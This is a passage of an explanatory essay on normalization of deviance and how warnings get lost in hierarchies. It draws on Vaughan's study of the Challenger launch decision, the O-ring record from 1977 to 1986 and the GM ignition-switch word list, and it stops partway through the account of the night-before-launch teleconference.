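# Normalization of deviance and the silencing of warnings inside organizations

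## What normalization of deviance means and how warnings are lost in a hierarchy

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept, through repeated official decisions, a condition its own standards once ruled out. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Safety specialists have since applied the idea to aviation and medicine, and critics now apply it to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

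Normalization of deviance often occurs alongside a second problem, in which people close to a dangerous technology notice that something is wrong, but their warning never reaches anyone who could stop the work, or arrives too weak to act on. Both problems occurred in the Challenger case, but they can also occur separately. A team of five in one room can talk itself into tolerating a fault, and a large company can lose a warning about a fault that nobody agreed to tolerate.

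### Deviance that follows the rules

Vaughan's first theory was amoral calculation, meaning that managers had knowingly traded safety for gain. She was writing a comparative book on misconduct by organizations, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident seemed to have found a case in which managers under schedule pressure broke internal rules and kept a dispute with engineers from their superiors. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) described why she abandoned this explanation. She checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedural documents and found that all three actions complied with the rules. Commissioners had, for example, taken "waive" to mean "ignore", but a waiver at NASA was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review.

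Instead, Vaughan found a sequence that repeated from flight to flight. After a mission, engineers find an anomaly, a result that departs from the design's predictions. They first treat it as a possible sign of danger. Then they analyze it, calculate that the part still has margin, and record the damage as an acceptable risk, with a figure for how much is tolerable. When the next mission returns safely, that figure becomes a precedent, so engineers judge somewhat worse damage against a standard that already allows for some. At NASA the part was the O-ring, a rubber-like seal in the booster rockets, and Vaughan called the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

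The engineers in this sequence examine the damage carefully every time and believe what they sign. Popular use of the term has drifted away from this. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the deviations as departures from "safety protocols", and people now apply the phrase to pilots who skip checklists. Such shortcuts are dangerous, but an auditor can find them by checking the rulebook, whereas an auditor at NASA would have found a complete file.

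Her verdict of mistake rather than misconduct depends partly on her decision at the outset that misconduct required a broken rule. A reader can accept everything she found in the archive and still think that people who wrote rules permitting flight with a known flaw, or who worked comfortably under them, bear some blame. When she sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who had fought the launch hardest, objected to her interpretation, saying, "You make us sound like puppets." The others' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her account cleared several of them of wrongdoing.

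Engineers also follow these steps when they are right. Most complicated machines produce odd results that turn out to be harmless, and engineers learn what matters by reclassifying them. Vaughan acknowledged this when she called the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change". To judge whether a group was wrong to relax its standard, one has to ask whether the evidence it relied on could have revealed the danger. A run of safe outcomes usually could not have. If a fault destroys one vehicle in 25 on average, there is still about a 38% chance that 24 in a row will return safely (0.96 to the 24th power).

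### What keeps the acceptance in place

Vaughan's theory has three components, which she named the production of culture, the culture of production and structural secrecy.

The production of culture happens inside the work group. By repeating the sequence, engineers and managers built a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. Vaughan was surprised that they had built it together, because the commissioners had portrayed a long struggle between cautious engineers and reckless managers. But the engineers who opposed the last flight had also produced the charts that justified earlier ones.

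She explains the group's persistence by the culture of production. Congress and the White House had cut NASA's budgets and made efficiency the measure of success, and the agency's leaders responded by speeding up the launch schedule. Engineers get used to tight budgets, deadlines and hierarchy during their training, and they regard compromise between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. People feel this pressure without being ordered to hurry. One engineer told investigators that nobody has to explain the importance of the schedule to someone whose colleagues are working round the clock.

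Structural secrecy is the loss of information through the division of work and reporting lines, without anyone hiding it. People at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but the structure concealed how serious it was. The signals were spread over years, and they were mixed (a flight with damage, a fix, then several clean flights) or weak (damage from a cause unlikely to recur). Once damage became frequent, people treated it as routine. NASA's own safety reviewers relied on information from the engineers whose work they were checking. Outside regulators were more independent, but they inspected rarely, and they heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for health-care staff, describes structural secrecy as a "tendency toward secrecy within silos". That is a different diagnosis, and it would lead to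 telling people to be more open, which does little where they already are.

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on official inquiries into British accidents, the British sociologist Barry Turner had already described an incubation period before a disaster, when warning signs build up unrecognized because they conflict with what everyone believes about the hazard. On Vaughan's chronology, this period lasted nearly a decade for the shuttle's boosters. Normalization of deviance is one process that can occur during this period. Turner listed others, including a conspicuous lesser problem that draws attention from the real one, officials who brush off complaints from outsiders, and safety rules that people ignore because they regard them as out of date. An incubation period can be identified only after the disaster, so people in an organization with many unresolved warnings cannot tell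 from those warnings alone whether they are in one.

### How a warning weakens on its way up

Suppose an engineer writes that a valve stuck in three of twenty cold tests, that she does not know why, and that she would not ship the product until she does. Her manager, who has eleven other items to report, writes that the team is investigating a valve anomaly. On the director's slide, the valve gets a yellow marker and the words "mitigation in progress". Everyone has told the truth, but the director does not learn how often the valve failed, that the engineer does not know the cause, or that she advised waiting.

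NASA's review before each launch had four tiers. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, Vaughan found, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data or the ambiguity. Condensing can also make a warning sound stronger than it was. The commissioners who investigated the Challenger accident had three months and relied on staff to digest some 9,000 pages of interviews. They reported that the writer of a 1977 memo had called the booster design "unacceptable". Vaughan found that in the original memo, the writer had called making "no change" unacceptable and then listed acceptable designs.

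Warnings are lost to self-interest as well as to brevity. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that subordinates act to please the people who can promote them. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, the problem is worst in governments and nonprofits, where no profit figure shows who has done well and supervisors rely on flattery, seniority and popularity instead. Safety work has the same problem even in a profitable company, because its product is accidents that do not happen. Reporting bad news about safety therefore harms the person who reports it in definite ways, while the benefit is invisible. Each rank has to shorten what it passes up, and opinion writers at Mises Wire, describing Tullock's argument, say that the picture of a hierarchy distilling information for its leader ignores whether anyone has an incentive to pass on the best summary.

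The economist Anthony Downs, author of *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), used the phrase "authority leakage" for the loss of content in orders as they move down a hierarchy. A writer at Econlib calls the matching loss on the way up "information leakage". If each rank passes on a share *r* of the information it receives, and the information is passed on *n* times, the share that arrives is *r* to the power *n*. If six ranks each pass on half, 1/64 of the information arrives, or about 1.6%.

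| Share each rank passes on | After 2 ranks | After 4 ranks | After 6 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |

The top row is perhaps the more disturbing. Six managers who each pass on nine-tenths of what they hear would all seem conscientious, but together they would lose nearly half of the information.

The calculation assumes that every rank cuts the same share, that it cuts without regard to importance, that there is only one route up, and that nobody at the top asks questions. Real hierarchies differ on all four points. Managers have to cut, because a chief executive could not absorb everything. If they choose well, a grave warning can reach the top intact even though 98% of the information is cut. But if they pass on what pleases their superiors, they cut the warning first, and 1.6% overstates how much of it gets through.

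Extra routes can, in theory, make a warning much more likely to reach the top. If each rank has a one-half chance of forwarding a given warning, one chain of six delivers it one time in 64, and ten separate chains deliver it at least once about 15% of the time. Adding to one chain a direct line to the top that works half the time raises the chance from 1.6% to about 51%. These gains depend on the routes being independent. If everyone along them believes the fault is harmless, ten chains work no better than one. The calculation also leaves out how a warning is interpreted. Vaughan found that at NASA the damage was reported up the hierarchy, but as acceptable.

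### The words General Motors' engineers learned to avoid

At the carmaker General Motors (GM), written guidance filtered the language of warnings. GM took about a decade to recall cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. In his 2014 report, Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, drew attention to a 2008 presentation that taught employees how to write about possible safety problems. It listed 68 terms to avoid, according to Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn’t use*. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "Hindenburg", but CNNMoney (2014) reported that the list also included plain words such as "safety", "serious", "failure" and "defect". The presentation supplied substitutes, and ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* gives several from the Valukas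 report. Employees were to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

Part of the advice was sound. The presentation's model sentence described wipers that ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes, which is more useful to a repair engineer than "widowmaker". But the word "defect" has legal consequences. The *Consent Order* (2014) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applies a law that requires a manufacturer to notify the agency within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. GM's presentation warned that the word could count as a legal admission. An engineer who writes "does not perform to design" may be describing the same part, but the phrase gives a reader no reason to ask whether the five days have begun. In the settlement, GM admitted notifying the regulator late, paid $35 million,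 and agreed to training that would "expressly disavow" statements "diluting the safety message".

The word list probably did not cause the delay, since the habit was older. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that the first draft of a December 2005 service bulletin said the cars could "stall", but the version sent to dealers and the regulator did not. According to the ABA Journal, GM staff had also classified stalling as a "customer convenience" issue, and so did not treat it as a safety question. Whether this was an honest misclassification is disputed. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that he had left out material showing that GM's top managers did consider stalling a safety defect, and that his report amounted to "a corporate defense". If the group is right, GM's conduct was closer to amoral calculation than to what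 Vaughan described.

NASA had no list of this kind, and strong words lost their force through overuse. NASA officially classified the consequences of failure as a "catastrophe" for the boosters and more than 700 other shuttle parts. Colleagues who wanted to convey real worry spoke of "a bad day".

### Silence, and how it feeds acceptance

Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes a passage from the Valukas report in which GM employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Valukas treated the belief as a kind of urban myth, so a rumor was apparently enough to keep them from taking notes.

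In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used the term organizational silence for the widespread withholding of concerns by staff who think that speaking up is useless or risky. They argued that this silence is collective and that individual timidity does not explain it. In their account, managers dislike negative feedback, and many also believe that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore keep decisions at the top and react badly to objections. Staff watch what happens to colleagues who speak up, talk to one another about it, and may come to think the risk is greater than it is. Morrison and Milliken offered this as theory, and experiments and surveys have since tested parts of it.

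Silence differs from structural secrecy in that somebody knows of a problem and holds back. One engineer told the Challenger investigators of wishing to have done everything possible to stop the launch, then added, "really I'm not of that grade structure or anything". If the first person to know says nothing, it doesn't matter how faithfully the ranks above would have passed the warning on.

Normalization makes all of these losses worse. Once officials have recorded a fault as acceptable, another report of it is no longer news, and a manager who has to shorten a briefing will drop it early. The people at the top then approve the next step based on a record that no longer mentions any doubt, and their approval becomes a precedent that the next objector has to overturn. By then the objector must show that the activity is dangerous, when its proponents should have to show that it is safe. Often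 only an accident would produce the data to settle the matter. Engineers who lose that argument, or watch a colleague lose it, have less reason to raise it again, and their silence looks like agreement to everyone above them. NASA's launch review was open to all and designed to be adversarial, but on Vaughan's account it ended up approving the pattern it was meant to catch.

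## Challenger: how O-ring damage became an accepted risk, 1977 to 1985

Challenger broke up after hot gas burned through a joint in its right-hand booster rocket. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident in 1986, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, placed the leak between the booster's two lower segments and found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. NASA engineers had first objected to the joint's design in 1977, more than three years before the shuttle first flew.

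Each booster was a stack of steel segments packed with solid fuel, which crews joined at the launch site. At each of these field joints, a rim on the upper segment (the tang) slotted into a U-shaped channel on the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the booster between the metal faces. Putty filled the space on the inside to protect the rubber from the heat of the burning fuel. At ignition, the pressure inside the booster would push the putty toward the rings and squeeze the air ahead of it, forcing the first ring, called the primary, into the gap between the faces and sealing it. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it would seal the gap in the same way. Another pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle.

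If the joint works as designed, hot gas never touches the rubber O-rings. According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected gas to reach them, let alone burn them. Any erosion, however shallow, therefore meant that the joint was not working as its designers had expected.

Thiokol had borrowed the joint from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets of its day, and added a second O-ring. But Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to shield its single ring, whereas Thiokol's rings had to bear most of the pressure. In 1973 NASA's selection board had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, but chose it because it was the cheapest. NASA officials praised the second ring and the test port between the two rings as features that would raise reliability and cut costs, but both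 later contributed to the joint's problems.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a booster case by filling it with water and raising the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The steel held, but instruments at one joint showed the tang and clevis bending away from each other, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would press together. This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, opened the gap at the primary ring by as much as 0.052 inches. A wider gap is harder to seal, and the metal could also lift off the secondary ring, leaving the joint without a backup.

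Thiokol's engineers did not think the result showed a serious problem, and they planned no further tests to check. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, disagreed. In January 1978 one of them, Leon Ray, wrote a memo, signed by his branch chief John Miller, that called better sealing "mandatory" to prevent "catastrophic failure". A year later they sent another, which described Thiokol's position as "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to either memo. Ray then took the data to two seal manufacturers. Staff at one told him that the gap was larger than any they had encountered and suggested he consider a different type of seal. Thiokol apparently never received the memos, and no record shows that anyone told the company about the visits.

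In 1980 NASA's shuttle certification committee asked for full-scale firings with the fuel at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. The booster program answered that its existing and scheduled tests were enough.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness. No booster recovered from a later flight had deeper erosion on a primary ring in a field joint. Yet nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had caused the erosion and began testing how crews applied the putty.

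In 1982, five years after the water test, Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring could not be relied on once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. NASA rated parts by what would happen if they failed, and the joint had been "Criticality 1R", meaning that a total failure could destroy the shuttle but a backup existed. Marshall therefore removed the R on 17 December. The new entry listed the consequence of a leak as the loss of "mission, vehicle and crew".

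A part without a backup violated one of NASA's own design requirements, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. A waiver was a signed exception to a requirement, though the commissioners had at first misunderstood the term. NASA headquarters approved one on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two NASA managers told investigators that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

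The new rating hardly changed what people believed. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program in 1983, testified that he had approved the waiver on the assumption that both seals would work except when the parts' dimensions combined unfavorably. Documents at both Thiokol and Marshall still called the joint 1R long afterwards. NASA had formally stopped treating the second seal as a backup, but its managers relied on it to justify flights for another three years.

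### Two turns of the cycle

Vaughan divided the process by which NASA accepted the damage into five steps: a signal of danger, an official act acknowledging it, a review of the evidence, an official act accepting the risk, and a launch. The Commission's documents make it possible to follow the steps after two flights. (After its ninth flight NASA switched to codes such as 41-B, and Challenger's last flight was 51-L.)

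| Step | After flight 41-B, February 1984 | After flight 51-C, January 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Erosion of the primary rings in one field joint and one nozzle joint | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat on a secondary ring for the first time |
| Acknowledgment | Thiokol files a problem report and Marshall opens a tracking record | Marshall's booster manager orders a recap of every incident so far |
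| Review | Thiokol calculates that erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring cut to 0.095 inches holds in a test | An 18-page analysis finds that cold made the leak more likely and that the next flight could see the same |
| Acceptance | The top-level review approves the flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" | The top-level review accepts the risk, citing its decision on 41-C |
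| Launch | Flight 41-C, 6 April 1984: a nozzle ring erodes | Flight 51-D (planned as 51-E), 12 April 1985: two nozzle rings erode |

The acceptance in the first column depended on the difference between 0.090 and 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. Several people questioned it. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, wrote that Thiokol had not shown how well a ring sealed once erosion had damaged it, and that Ray disputed Thiokol's figures for joint rotation. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, reminded Marshall that Titan had flown over a thousand such joints without a failure, and said he thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, asked for a formal review of how the joints were sealed. Thiokol was due to finish its part by the end of May 1984, but the final response came in August 1985, after eight more flights.

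The damage had also become common by then, partly because of a NASA safety check. Before launch, technicians pumped air through the port between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Putty could hold that pressure by itself and hide a bad ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the test pressure in stages, from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, to blow through the putty. The air left holes in it, and at ignition the holes focused the hot gas into jets aimed at the rubber. The share of flights with anomalies in the nozzle joint rose from 12% at the lowest test pressure to 56% and then 88% as the pressure increased. Witnesses from both organizations told the Commission that they had known of the connection. They chose the higher pressure anyway because it gave them confidence that the ring had sealed. The choice was defensible, but it made erosion an expected result of the test rather than an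 occasional surprise.

On flight 51-C, gas got past a primary ring before it sealed, which no field joint had shown before. Engineers called this blow-by, and the grease between the rings came back black. (A nozzle joint had shown blow-by on flight 41-D the previous August.) In earlier field-joint erosion, a jet of gas had worn away part of a primary ring that had already sealed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described blow-by as a race between the ring closing the gap and the gas eroding the ring. But the top-level review accepted the 51-C damage by citing its decision on 41-C, which concerned jets striking a ring already in place. It also cited "redundancy", more than two years after Marshall had removed the R from the rating.

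Along the way, 18 pages were cut to one chart, and the mention of temperature was dropped. Thiokol had described the cold before flight 51-C as the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so a repeat may have seemed unlikely.

Each time NASA accepted O-ring damage, it set a new baseline for judging the next case. The design allowed no erosion, but after 41-B NASA allowed up to 0.090 inches, and after 51-C it allowed gas to get past a primary ring in a field joint. None of these steps looked large compared with the one before, and few reviewers had occasion to compare them with the original design. The damage was also easier to accept because anomalies were common. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on the shuttle accidents, Vaughan points out that every mission produced them on many parts. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled the boosters as "probably one of the least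 worrisome things we had in the program".

### A constraint waived six times

In June 1985 Thiokol's staff took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Gas had also eroded the secondary ring by 0.032 inches, but that ring held. The primary ring's erosion was nearly twice the earlier calculated maximum of 0.090 inches and more than twice a newer estimate of 0.070 inches.

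Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded with a launch constraint, which by Marshall's definition blocked further launches until engineers had fixed the problem or could explain why it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He told the commissioners that a constraint required him to show, before each launch, that recent damage was "within our experience base". That is a weaker test, because NASA's experience by then included a ring that had failed completely.

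Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why the failure had not made him doubt the same kind of calculation for the field joints. Mulloy replied that technicians had checked the failed ring at the lower pressure, where putty could hide a leak, and that the field joints already got the higher-pressure test. This was a reasonable explanation for one ring, but the calculation assumed that the primary ring always seals, and 51-C had already shown gas getting past two primary rings in field joints that had passed the higher-pressure test.

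Marshall never told the two upper levels of NASA management about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to. In December 1985, before anyone had fixed the O-ring problem, Thiokol proposed closing it in the tracking system. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the commissioners, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the proposal, but staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, which he called a mistake. Challenger flew five days later with no record of either a constraint or a waiver.

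Boisjoly had drawn the opposite conclusion from 51-B. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, to make management "fully aware of the seriousness" of the erosion problem, according to the text reproduced by the Online Ethics Center. He called the policy of flying while the company worked on a solution "mistakenly accepted". If a field joint behaved as the nozzle joint had, he argued, the secondary ring could not keep up with the opening gap, success would be "a jump ball", and failure would mean "loss of human life". He asked for a dedicated team to work on the problem.

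He got one. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall also briefed people at NASA headquarters who had the power to stop the shuttle. They presented most of the facts, including every case of erosion so far. In their charts, they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but they recommended flying on, provided that crews used the higher test pressure and kept the joints clean. The Commission judged that the briefing contained enough to require a fix before the next flight.

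The new team got little help. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on 1 October with the word "HELP!" and wrote that eight to ten engineers were committed to the work. Another Thiokol engineer had proposed thicker O-rings as a quick measure. One objection was that thicker rings would not suit the joints Thiokol assembled in its own plant, so quality inspectors might confuse two nearly identical sizes. Ebeling came to believe that the company should not ship any more motors until it had solved the problem. When a commissioner asked whether he had told anyone this, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

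### What 24 safe flights could show

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times and come back 24 times, a run that even a failure rate of one in 25 would produce 38% of the time. The highest failure rate *p* that the record cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one at which 24 safe flights in a row have only a 5% chance:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A vehicle that killed its crew on about one flight in nine would still have a one-in-twenty chance of completing this many flights without a fatal accident. The calculation assumes that every flight carries the same risk, so it does not apply to a launch in conditions that NASA had never tried.

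In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist and commissioner Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The program's 24 safe flights were too few to settle which estimate was right, because a record like that had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and a 99.98% chance if the managers were. To support the managers' figure by flying alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for some 820 years.

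Feynman wondered where the managers' number had come from. NASA officials had argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and he asked whether that meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials said they relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." Feynman wrote that if judgment was the standard, it was odd that the engineers' judgment differed so much from the managers' claim. Historical data supported the engineers, since 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman allowed that the failure rate might be lower for mature rockets, perhaps 1 in 50, and that special care might bring it below 1 in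 100. The shuttle carried two boosters, which doubled the risk.

Engineers and managers were less clearly divided than the opening of Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission report suggests. For the chance of a failure in the shuttle's main engines, he recorded estimates of 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from engineers at Marshall, 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant, and 1 in 100,000 from NASA's management. The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate closer to management's than to the consultant's.

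Feynman's best-known objection was to the "safety factor of three" that officials cited in deciding that Challenger was safe to launch after the erosion on 51-C. The gas had eaten through only a third of the ring's radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when the cut reached a full radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge. An engineer who gives a bridge a safety factor of three designs it to carry three times the expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not meant to crack. Knowing how far the crack would have to run before the bridge fell is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know what determines how far it runs.

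Mulloy told the commissioners that rings with 0.125 inches cut away still sealed, which was about two and a half times the worst erosion on any field joint. Feynman would answer that the worst erosion so far was not a limit. Thiokol had calculated a limit with a mathematical model, but the model was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, and Feynman found that the data points were scattered by up to a factor of two above and below the curve. If the same scatter applied to the 0.090 inches on which NASA had based its decision to fly 41-C, a 5% margin was far too small to rely on.

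Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot does not make the next one any safer. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan rejecting the comparison because engineering analysis, along with the success of later missions, had convinced managers and engineers that it was safe to fly. The two accounts partly agree, since Feynman also wrote that officials had "fooled themselves", which implies that they sincerely believed it was safe. He was criticizing the quality of the analysis, and Vaughan's evidence that people believed it does not answer that criticism.

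Feynman found the same drift in the main engines. At first, NASA appears to have followed the practice of the FAA, the civil aviation regulator, and approved an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run twice as long without failure. Under that practice, a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. After cracks appeared in one engine at 1,375 seconds, NASA set the limit for blades at 1,375 seconds. It then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had yet failed.

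The shuttle's flight software was the exception. Independent testers took an adversarial attitude toward the programmers and treated every error found late in testing as serious, even if it had done no harm. Feynman saw no sign of standards slipping there, though managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they were expensive and the software had a good record.

### The flights that managers left off the chart

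A good deal more information lay in the damaged rings than in the safe returns. The Commission compared damage to the field joints with the temperature of the joint at launch. All four flights at 63°F or below had shown erosion, blow-by or excessive heating. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had. (Those 20 include the fourth flight, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights were all among the seven with O-ring damage. This figure slightly overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the Commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data.

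On the night before the launch, managers missed the link between cold and O-ring damage because they looked at a chart of only the seven damaged flights. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalyzed the data in a 1989 paper. *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout by Cherry, reprints the paper's introduction and both versions of the chart. In the managers' version, the points form a rough U. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three distressed rings, a warm one at 75°F had two, and the flights in between had one each. Managers took this as evidence that temperature did not matter. They had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights carried no information about temperature. When the statisticians added them, nearly all fell on the warm side of the chart and none on the cold side. Cherry wonders whether the managers would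 have seen the trend even in their own chart if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with some quantity, here temperature. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch, and that waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

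The estimate for 31°F relies on extending a curve 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest flight. Three ground firings between 40 and 49°F had left the O-rings undamaged, although Thiokol fired those motors on their sides and did not set them up as they would be in flight. People who doubted the effect of cold in 1985 could cite these firings.

Early in 1985, prompted by the damage on 51-C, Thiokol's engineers also measured the effect of temperature on the O-rings directly. They squeezed the rings between metal plates, then drew the plates apart at roughly the rate the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. According to Thiokol, the secondary ring had little chance of sealing later than about a third of a second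 after ignition. The engineers reported the results in June, and the company sent them to Marshall in August. On 10 September it presented its erosion predictions and its concerns about the secondary ring to Marshall, but did not mention temperature.

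## Challenger: the engineers' objection on the night before launch

On 27 January 1986, crosswinds forced the launch team to call off that day's attempt and aim for 9:38 the next morning. According to the Presidential Commission's chronology, Lawrence Wear, who ran the rocket motor office at NASA's Marshall center, then asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any worries about the cold, given what it had said after flight 51-C. The question reached Robert Ebeling in Utah, who called the seal engineers together. They met for an hour and were, he recalled, "very adamant" about the cold. The forecast was far below any temperature at which the boosters had flown, and below the range for which Thiokol had qualified them.

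Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, and told him the night might get as cold as 18°F. In an interview with the documentary maker Retro Report, McDonald remembered answering, "Good grief." He got the launch center's forecast, a low of 22°F and about 26°F at launch time, and told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, because he wanted engineers, not program managers, to make the decision. Then he asked Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy to set up a conference call.

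Participants in a short first call at 5:45 p.m. later disagreed about what they had heard. Thiokol favored delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was raising questions that the right people should look into. Lovingood called Reinartz at 6:30 and told him that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. He also told Reinartz to alert Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program one level above them, but Reinartz did not do so.

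### The call and the caucus

The main call began at 8:45 p.m., with 34 people on the line in Utah, Alabama and Florida. They had faxed charts, some of them handwritten, but no video. Bench tests suggested that the rings could seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, and were less likely to seal between 170 and 330. Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber, thicken the grease and reduce the squeeze on the ring, which might delay sealing into the later period. He said that pushing a cold ring into the gap was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

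Roger Boisjoly's main evidence was flight 51-C, whose O-rings Thiokol calculated to have been at 53°F. After the flight, the grease between the rings was jet black along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two of the joints. Lund presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the rings colder than 53°F. Aerossurance notes that Thiokol had never recommended against a launch before.

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for a recommendation, and Kilminster said he could not go against his engineers. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the basis on which NASA had been flying. He also objected that Thiokol was creating a launch rule for joint temperature on the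 eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. Witnesses at Kennedy remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy said the quotation was out of context and that he doubted the words had gone out over the phone line.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. In testimony before the Presidential Commission, McDonald said that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" its data, and Mulloy denied directing anyone. Both statements fit Lund's account, in which NASA's managers rejected Thiokol's rationale and asked the company to consider their own, and Thiokol then asked for the break.

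The discussion, planned for five minutes, lasted thirty. About ten engineers sat with four senior managers, and the most senior, Jerald Mason, opened by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who had measured how slowly cold rings spring back, walked up the table and sketched the joint on a pad. He stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried showing photographs of the blackened grease, then gave up too. He testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Some engineers later said, however, that they would have supported the decision.

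Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, who ran Thiokol's space division, made the decision without polling the engineers. They argued that a primary ring could lose about three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that if it was slow to seal, the secondary ring would already be in position.

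During the half-hour caucus, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida. He understood that the motor was qualified for 40 to 90°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below 40. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine". The propellant insulates itself so well that hours at 100 below zero would cool it only a few degrees, so its average temperature is a poor guide to the temperature of a thin rubber ring. But just before the caucus, McDonald had also asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took McDonald's remark as an argument for launching, and the point about the secondary ring became one of the managers' two grounds for launching.

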